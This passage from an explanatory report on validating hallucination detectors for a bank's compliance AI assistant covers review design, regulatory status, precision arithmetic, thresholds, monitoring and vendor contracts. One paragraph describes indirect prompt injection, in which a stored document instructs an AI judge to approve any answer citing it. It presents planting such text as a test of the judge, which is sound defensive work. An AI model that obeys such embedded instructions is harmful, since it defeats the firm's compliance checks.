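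The reasoning from the maze task applies well to directives, though the two are very different. An officer with a long queue is more likely to check a citation that links to the right sentence than one that links to a 100-page document. None of these four experiments tested compliance officers at work, who review similar answers every day and may grow less careful after a long run of correct ones.

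### Doubts about human review

Some officials doubt that human review is a reliable safeguard. In *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, Jakubowski (2026) reported in February that industry participants had told the Bank of England that the approach was under strain. They said that generative and agentic systems were moving into core processes for which existing controls were unsuitable. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that executives of the Bank and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, also had doubts about the approach and suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

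These remarks did not change any rule, but the September record illustrates the concern. A compliance officer approved the bad answer, and nothing on her screen showed that the policy had expired. If the firm had treated her approval as its main safeguard, it would have blamed her for an error she had little chance of catching.

A senior manager who is accountable for the assistant overall still needs a way to catch individual errors, such as a wrong deletion rule, before the archive acts on them. A reviewer may remember that the firm reissued its policy in July, which no comparison with the retrieved text could reveal. She can also delay an irreversible action while a colleague checks the law.

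According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB describes six forms of human oversight, ranging from directly approving every decision to handling only exceptions. Firms should choose among them according to how material, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use is. A firm could therefore reserve direct approval for answers that lead someone to change a deletion rule.

Approval works better if the reviewer is asked to confirm that the cited policy is the current version and that the answer includes every exception in the cited paragraph. If she is asked only to approve the answer, she may just judge whether it sounds right. The more specific request resembles the instruction that helped Claude Fable, although nobody has shown that it would help people as much.

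### Explanations that save the reviewer time

An explanation is useful to a reviewer if she can check it against the source faster than she could answer the question herself. She would have to find Article 16(7), ESMA's guidance, the national law and the firm's policy to answer the question about call recordings from scratch, but to check the bad answer she needs only the article opened at its last subparagraph, with the date of the version.

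Two pages of the model's reasoning would fail this test, because the reviewer would have to read them and still open the article, since the reasoning could be unfaithful or based on a misreading. Barez and colleagues accept that showing a chain of thought can help people follow a complicated answer, but they advise against treating it as sufficient evidence without further checks. A compliance assistant could put the provision next to the answer and keep the reasoning behind a link for investigators.

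Citations do not help a reviewer notice omissions, such as the missing national law. For recurring questions, the compliance department can give the reviewer a short list of the sources and exceptions that a complete answer must cover.

Some questions depend on so many provisions that checking the answer takes as long as writing it. In those cases, the assistant would be more useful if it only collected the relevant provisions, with their dates and definitions, and left the conclusion to the officer.

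## How should a firm validate a detector and decide when it may block an answer?

Reviewers cannot read every answer closely, so a firm may want to use a hallucination detector to select answers for review or to block some before staff see them. The firm should first test the detector on its own questions, because published scores come mostly from other kinds of text. How formal the test must be depends partly on whether supervisors would count the detector as a model.

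### Is the detector a model?

SR 26-2, the model guidance from the Federal Reserve and other US agencies, covers complex quantitative methods that produce numerical estimates. It excludes generative and agentic AI but includes "non-generative, non-agentic AI models". The agencies do not mention hallucination detectors, so the table below is only one reading.

| Detector | Likely status under SR 26-2 | Reason |
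|---|---|---|
| Entailment or span-level classifier | Arguably a model | Non-generative AI that outputs probabilities |
| Embedding similarity | Unclear | Outputs a number, but may not be "complex" |
| Semantic entropy | Unclear | A statistical formula applied to generated answers |
| Prompted or fine-tuned generative judge | Excluded | Generative AI, even if it outputs a number |
| Rule that rejects expired documents | Not a model | Deterministic software with no statistical theory behind it |

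A bank could object that its classifier is only part of a compliance assistant, and that the guidance excludes such assistants. The boundary is hard to draw, and CRA notes that agentic systems often contain traditional models. Lawyers and consultants also see the new definition of a model as narrower than the old one. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) suggests that the agencies wanted fewer systems to count as models, and CRA thinks some machine-learning techniques may no longer qualify. The software vendor Domino reads the guidance as still covering classifiers used for credit or fraud, but it lists hallucination monitoring among the controls for generative AI, which the guidance excludes.

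The closest published analogy is to AI agents that help banks validate other models. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) interprets SR 26-2 as covering the models being validated but leaving the agents to the bank's own governance. By this analogy, a generative judge would also be left to the bank's own governance. The analogy is imperfect because the assistant that the judge checks is outside the guidance, whereas the models that the agents examine are covered.

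Banks already disagreed before April about whether to validate generative AI. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a Risk.net commentary, reports that most banks avoided validating tools such as Microsoft Copilot by classifying them as productivity tools, while Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated such tools by default. It quotes an AI head at a large bank as saying, "You cannot validate a foundation model." Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, disagrees and wants banks to classify generative systems and the applications built on them as models. He bases this on tests whose results he has kept confidential. The AI head's objection is weaker for a detector, because it does one narrow job and experts can mark its output as right or wrong.

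If a bank's policy followed the American definition exactly, replacing a classifier with a generative judge would remove the detector from model risk management, even though it served as the same control. Basing the policy on what the detector is used for avoids this. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* recommends that approach for AI in general, and the OCC's framework for examiners (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation. Since departing from SR 26-2 does not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, the classification mainly affects which internal process the detector goes through.

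UK and Canadian guidance does not require a model to produce numerical output, so the banks it covers should probably treat both classifiers and generative judges as models. The EU has no direct equivalent. CRA considers the European Central Bank's guide to internal models the nearest, but it governs models that calculate regulatory capital. European banks are still adapting their own rules. In McKinsey's survey, 32% had updated their definition of a model for generative AI, 18% had specific validation standards for it, and 4% had built dedicated validation tools. An international group could follow CRA's advice and keep one inventory that records each tool's purpose, then map it to each country's requirements.

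### What happens to 1,000 answers

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are hallucinated, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The detector flags 45 of the hallucinated answers and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 grounded answers, so about two-thirds of the 140 flags a reviewer receives are false alarms.

The share of flags that are correct (the detector's precision) depends on how often the assistant hallucinates:

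> precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of hallucinated answers, R is the recall and F is the false alarm rate. The detector is the same throughout the table, and only π changes.

| Answers hallucinated | Flags per 1,000 answers | Correct flags | Precision | Missed | Hallucinated share of unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 9 | 8% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 140 | 45 | 32% | 5 | 0.6% |
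| 22% | 276 | 198 | 72% | 22 | 3.0% |

The last row uses the hallucination rate that Cho and colleagues estimated for a Korean financial firm's chatbot. At that rate, most flags are correct. If the firm improved its search and cut the rate to 1%, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. Reviewers might then conclude that the detector had stopped working, although it had not changed.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor way to choose a detector. When 5% of answers are hallucinated, this detector is right about 900 of the 1,000 answers, or 90%. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 95%.

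A real detector may do worse than the illustrative one. As a judge in the K-FinHallu benchmark, GPT-5 had a recall of 77.5% and a false alarm rate of about 11%. At those rates, it would flag about 143 of the same 1,000 answers, of which 39 would be hallucinated, and it would miss 11 other hallucinated answers.

### When the detector checks each claim

Checking claims separately gives the reviewer more useful information, but each claim is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of grounded claims, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one claim in a fully grounded answer with eight claims is

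> 1 − (1 − 0.02)⁸ = 0.149

or about 15%. That would be 142 false alarms among the 950 grounded answers. To keep the rate at 10% per answer, the detector could wrongly flag only 1.3% of claims.

The errors may not be independent. If one missing definition causes the detector to flag every claim in an answer, the false alarms fall on fewer answers. Depending on how the errors cluster, the share of eight-claim answers with a false alarm can be anywhere from 2% to 16%, so the firm should measure it on whole answers and not just calculate it.

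Longer answers also produce more false alarms. The good answer about call recordings contains four claims, and the bad one contains two. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct claims, it has about an 8% chance of flagging something in the good answer, compared with 4% for a correct answer with two claims. A developer told to reduce flags could therefore shorten the assistant's answers, which may remove the exceptions first. A firm that sets a target for flags should also track omissions.

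### Designing the test

In their July 2026 position paper, *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun and colleagues argue that a firm should not approve a financial AI system on benchmark scores alone. They propose examining its data, design, performance, governance and technical implementation, then compiling the evidence to support approval, conditional approval or rejection. They report no experiments or detector scores, so the paper does not show how much better this method works than benchmark scores alone.

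Their advice, applied to a detector, is to define what counts as correct, incomplete or unsafe for the particular use before choosing measurements. For a compliance assistant, the firm would have to decide whether the detector should flag a true statement that has no source, and whether it should flag an answer that omits national law. Otherwise, two experts could label the same answer differently and both be right.

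The firm should test the detector on its own assistant's answers to questions that staff have asked. Two compliance experts can label each answer without seeing the detector's result or each other's labels, and a third can settle disagreements. They should record separately whether the passages support each claim and whether the claim is legally correct. In the September record, the sentence permitting deletion would be labeled "supported" and "wrong". It would not count against the detector, but it would show that the firm needs another control for expired documents.

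The firm must test the detector with exactly the inputs it will receive in use. If the live system passes it five passages, the firm should test it with those five, not with the whole article or the expert's model answer. The firm should also choose the threshold on one set of answers and measure performance on another, because a threshold tuned to the test set will make the detector look better than it is.

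#### How many answers to label

A test on a few dozen errors gives only a rough idea of recall. If a detector catches 45 of 50 hallucinated answers, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The number of hallucinated answers the firm needs for a given margin of error is roughly

> n = z²p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected recall, d is the margin, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a recall of 90% give or take 5 points, n is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or 139. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, experts would have to label about 2,800 randomly chosen answers to find that many. For a margin of 3 points, they would need 385 hallucinated answers and about 7,700 labels.

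The formula treats each answer as independent. Fifty questions about the retention period for calls may all fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one. The firm should therefore spread the sample across topics and provisions.

A firm can reduce the work of testing a detector by sampling more heavily from topics where the assistant often fails, then weighting the results to match normal use. It should not build the test set from answers the detector flagged, since that set would contain none of the errors the detector missed. If the test includes planted errors, the firm should report them separately from natural ones.

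#### Results by type of error

Payzun and colleagues warn that averages can hide rare but severe failures, and want results for each category and the worst individual cases. A detector with 90% overall recall might catch every wrong number but miss half of the unsupported permissions. Most of the answers that could cause a breach may be unsupported permissions.

To measure a detector's performance on each of five error types with a 5-point margin, a firm would need about 695 hallucinated answers, which means labelling some 13,900 answers if 5% are hallucinated. Most firms will have to accept wide confidence intervals for the rarer types. Even if a detector catches all 30 invented permissions in a test, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 catches without a miss. If a firm cannot collect that evidence for a dangerous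 type of error, it should send those answers to a person.

#### Independence from the generator

An AI judge built on the same model as the assistant may accept the assistant's mistakes as plausible. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason not to rely on a single AI judge. Payzun and colleagues add that judges can favor answers from their own model family and reward confident references even when they are invented.

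Using another provider's model as the judge helps, but the two models may have learned from similar data. To measure the effect, the firm can have several models answer the same questions and compare the judge's recall on each model's errors. If the judge catches 90% of one model's errors but only 70% of those made by a model from the judge's own family, the firm should use the lower figure or change the judge.

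Checks that do not use a language model are more independent. Software can confirm that a cited provision exists, that the quoted words appear in it, that a number in the answer appears in the passage, and that the document was in force on the relevant date. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* keeps a workflow without language models running as a fallback and a comparison for its AI agents. A firm could do the same for its judge to find out how many errors the judge catches that simple rules miss.

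Combining detectors can increase false alarms. Suppose two detectors each have 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, and the system flags an answer if either detector does. If their errors are independent, recall rises to 99%, but the false alarm rate rises to 19%, or about 180 of the 950 grounded answers. If they miss the same ungrounded answers, recall barely improves.

The people who validate the detector should also be independent of those who built or chose it. SR 26-2 places more emphasis on the rigour of the review than on the reviewers' place in the organisation, so a smaller bank would not need a separate department.

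Testing for indirect prompt injection warrants a specialist. In this attack, which *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* describes, text supplied by others contains instructions aimed at an AI system. For example, a document in the firm's collection could contain an instruction for a judge to approve any answer that cites it. The validator can plant such an instruction in a test document and check whether the verdict changes.

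#### Retesting after changes

A detector's measured recall applies only to the assistant, prompt and document collection it was measured on. A new version of the assistant's model may get fewer numbers wrong but make more subtle errors, so the detector's recall could fall even though the assistant has improved. A new prompt that asks for fuller answers will produce more claims and therefore more false alarms. If the firm adds a rulebook in another language, it needs test questions in that language.

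A change in the law can make the test set outdated, as well as the system. If legislators amend Article 16 of MiFID II, a stored answer of "five years" may still be grounded in the old passage but legally wrong from the date the amendment applies. Experts would then have to review the labels for every test question that relies on the article.

Răduță and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure for testing changes to an AI system. The firm first runs the new version on a fixed set of cases, then gives it a small share of live traffic, such as 10%, and returns to the old version if results get worse. In their invented example, a fix cuts the hallucination rate from 28% to 8% on 50 cases. A drop that large is convincing even with so few cases, but the true rate after the fix could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. A smaller decline in a detector's recall would be easy to miss on 50 cases.

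Sullivan & Cromwell note that the 2011 American guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year. The new text sets no interval. Retesting a detector after every relevant change makes more sense than retesting it once a year, though a vendor may not announce its changes.

### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors output a score, and the firm decides how high it must be before the system acts. A lower threshold catches more errors and raises more false alarms. If acting on a grounded answer costs *a*, and letting a hallucinated answer through costs *h*, the firm should act when the probability of hallucination is above

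> a / (a + h)

If an unnecessary review costs €10 of an officer's time, the threshold is 5% when a wrong answer typically causes €190 of harm and 0.1% when it typically causes €9,990.

In the example with 1,000 answers, 0.6% of the unflagged answers are hallucinated. If the harm from a hallucinated answer is more than about 170 times the cost of a review, even the average unflagged answer is worth reviewing, and the firm should have a person check every answer on that topic. The detector can then only help the reviewer decide where to look first. This calculation assumes that the reviewer would catch the error, so it may overstate the case for human review.

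The formula also requires a probability, and a judge's score of 0.6 does not necessarily mean a 60% chance of hallucination. The firm can check this by grouping its labelled answers by score and calculating what share of each group is hallucinated. The costs are harder to estimate, particularly for a breach that may never be discovered. But even rough estimates show that a question about where to find a form and one about when to delete records need different thresholds.

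### What to do with a flag

When a detector flags an answer, the system can block it, rewrite it, show it with a warning, or hold it for a reviewer. It can also search again first, which takes little compute and may find the missing source.

Blocking an answer prevents anyone from acting on it, but in the example two out of three blocked answers would have been fine. Staff still need an answer, and a broker who can't get one may guess or ask a public chatbot. Răduță and colleagues argue that a regulated firm nearly always loses less when its system refuses to answer than when it gives a confident wrong answer. That holds for questions about deletion dates, but it is less convincing when a broker has a client waiting on the phone.

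Rewriting saves staff time, but it can hide the problem, and the new text must be checked again. Warnings keep the answer available, but people learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. A reviewer can judge the flagged claim against the passage if she has time, but 140 flags at five minutes each take nearly twelve hours.

The right action depends on what the employee will do with the answer:

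| Question | If the answer is wrong | Action on a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the form for reporting a gift? | The employee loses a few minutes | Show the answer with a warning and a link |
| What must the client terms say about recording? | The lawyer may notice when she reads the source | Highlight the claim beside the passage |
| Can I take this order on my own phone? | The firm may fail to record an order | Hold the answer, show the rule and alert the officer on duty |
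| When may the archive delete call recordings? | The firm may destroy records for good | Block until an officer approves, even without a flag |

A firm should let a detector block answers by itself only where a wrong answer would be hard to reverse, someone can answer a blocked question in time, and the firm has tested the detector on that type of question. The firm should judge recall by the lower end of its confidence interval, since the measured figure may be too high. Blocking more widely is justified for some failures that a fixed rule can detect. If an answer cites a provision that does not exist or a policy that has expired, the system can withhold it with little risk of a false alarm, as long as the firm's list of documents and dates is correct.

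For high-impact workflows, Payzun and colleagues recommend shadow mode, in which a system runs on live cases without affecting them. The detector could score real answers for a month while staff use the assistant as before. The firm would then know how many answers the detector would have blocked, and experts could check a sample of them before the firm turned blocking on.

### Why "no flag" does not mean "verified"

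In the example, 5 of the 860 unflagged answers are hallucinated. Others may be grounded in an outdated source or leave out an exception. The bad answer about call recordings passed its grounding check in September because it matched an outdated policy. A green tick beside it would have implied to the archive administrator that somebody had confirmed the law, when the software had only compared the answer with that policy.

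A label like that could make staff less careful. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about workers who overlook mistakes because the AI is usually right. Treating a missing flag as approval becomes more natural as errors become rarer.

A more accurate message would be "The automated check found no unsupported claims. It did not check whether the sources are complete." If the system also checks dates, the message can include the version of each source. The firm should use "verified" only for answers that a named person has compared with the current law, and should name that person in the answer record.

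### Finding the errors that got through

Reviewers see the flagged answers, so they learn about false alarms every day. They learn about missed errors only if someone complains or an auditor happens to find one. The firm therefore needs experts to label a random sample of the unflagged answers as well.

A small sample is not enough when errors are rare. If experts check 100 of the 860 unflagged answers, they have a 54% chance of finding none of the 5 errors. A clean sample of 100 is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3%, or some 26 errors in the 860. If the system does not change, the firm can combine samples from several months, and 300 clean answers would lower that limit to about 1%. The firm can also sample more heavily from topics where a missed error matters most, such as record deletion.

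The results give a running estimate of recall. If experts check half of the unflagged answers and find 3 hallucinations, the firm can estimate that the detector missed about 6 in total. With 45 correct flags, its estimated recall would be 45 out of 51, or 88%. This estimate is rough, because finding one more hallucination in the sample would lower it to 85%.

A firm can detect some changes without labels. If the share of flagged answers jumps from 14% to 25% in a week, the assistant may have started writing longer answers, or someone may have loaded a poorly converted document. A sudden fall is just as suspicious, because the detector may have stopped receiving the passages.

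*Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (2025) argues that monitoring will take priority over validation for language models. It calls for firms to set limits in advance at which they disconnect the system and switch to a fallback that is ready for immediate use. For a compliance assistant, the fallback might be a plain search of the rulebook and an officer available by phone. That officer has to know the rules without the assistant's help, which gets harder the longer the firm relies on the assistant.

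Monitoring cannot fully replace testing before use, because it detects a wrong deletion rule only after the administrator has received the answer, and possibly after the archive has applied the rule. Monitoring is better suited to questions where the firm can correct a mistake.

### Recording overrides

When a reviewer releases an answer that the detector flagged, the firm should record the flagged claim, the passage, her decision, her reason, and the text the employee received. Suppose a detector flags "after that the firm may delete them", and the reviewer releases the answer because section 4.2 of the recording policy allows deletion. An auditor could see from her reason, but not from a record containing only "approved", that she relied on the policy without opening the directive.

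Overrides also provide new test cases, though they are not reliable labels. About 68% of the illustrative detector's flags are false alarms, so reviewers should override about that share. If they override 95%, the detector may have become worse, the assistant may have become better, or the reviewers may be releasing answers without reading them. A second expert can check a sample of the overrides to find out which explanation is right. The firm should also record when someone changes the threshold or switches the detector off, since either can affect thousands of answers.

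Such records could help in an examination. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework mentions that a bank's internal reports may include control exceptions. An override is a natural example, although the framework does not require banks to report it.

### Buying a detector

Many firms will buy a detector from a vendor, often the one that supplies the assistant. Commentators disagree about how demanding SR 26-2 is for these firms. CRA believes it sets a higher standard for understanding a vendor's model, while Sullivan & Cromwell describe it as less demanding than the 2011 guidance, with no explicit call for contingency plans. Sullivan & Cromwell's reading fits the text better, since the agencies describe only "sound practice". But that practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance, and a small bank may struggle to get this information from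 a large vendor.

A vendor's accuracy figure means little without details of the test. The firm should ask what share of the test answers were hallucinated, whether the errors were natural or planted, how the vendor defined hallucination, and whether it used the same answers to choose the threshold. It should also ask for recall and false alarm rates on regulatory text. If the vendor has tested the detector only on company filings, the firm's own test will provide the first relevant evidence.

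*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* comes from FlowX.AI, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, and its title can suggest more than the product does. Răduță and colleagues explain that the underlying model can still hallucinate, and that the phrase refers to a system built to contain these errors. They also point out that a judge that catches 95% of unsupported answers lets one in twenty through. Their argument for adding more layers is reasonable, but the insurer in their case study is invented and its figures are illustrative, so the paper provides no measured error rate for the complete system.

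A firm can run the vendor's detector on its own labelled answers even if it cannot inspect the model. It should keep those answers from the vendor, who could otherwise tune the product to them. Smaller banks could share the cost, and CRA sees a case for pooled approaches and common validation standards. A shared test set would cover public rules well but not each bank's internal policies, so each bank would still have to write some of its own questions.

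The contract should require the vendor to notify the firm before changing the detector and to give it access to the detector's scores, version numbers and the passages behind each flag. The firm can also rerun a fixed set of answers every week to detect changes the vendor did not announce. If the same company supplies the assistant and the detector, it has a commercial reason to set a threshold that produces few flags, so the firm should control that setting.
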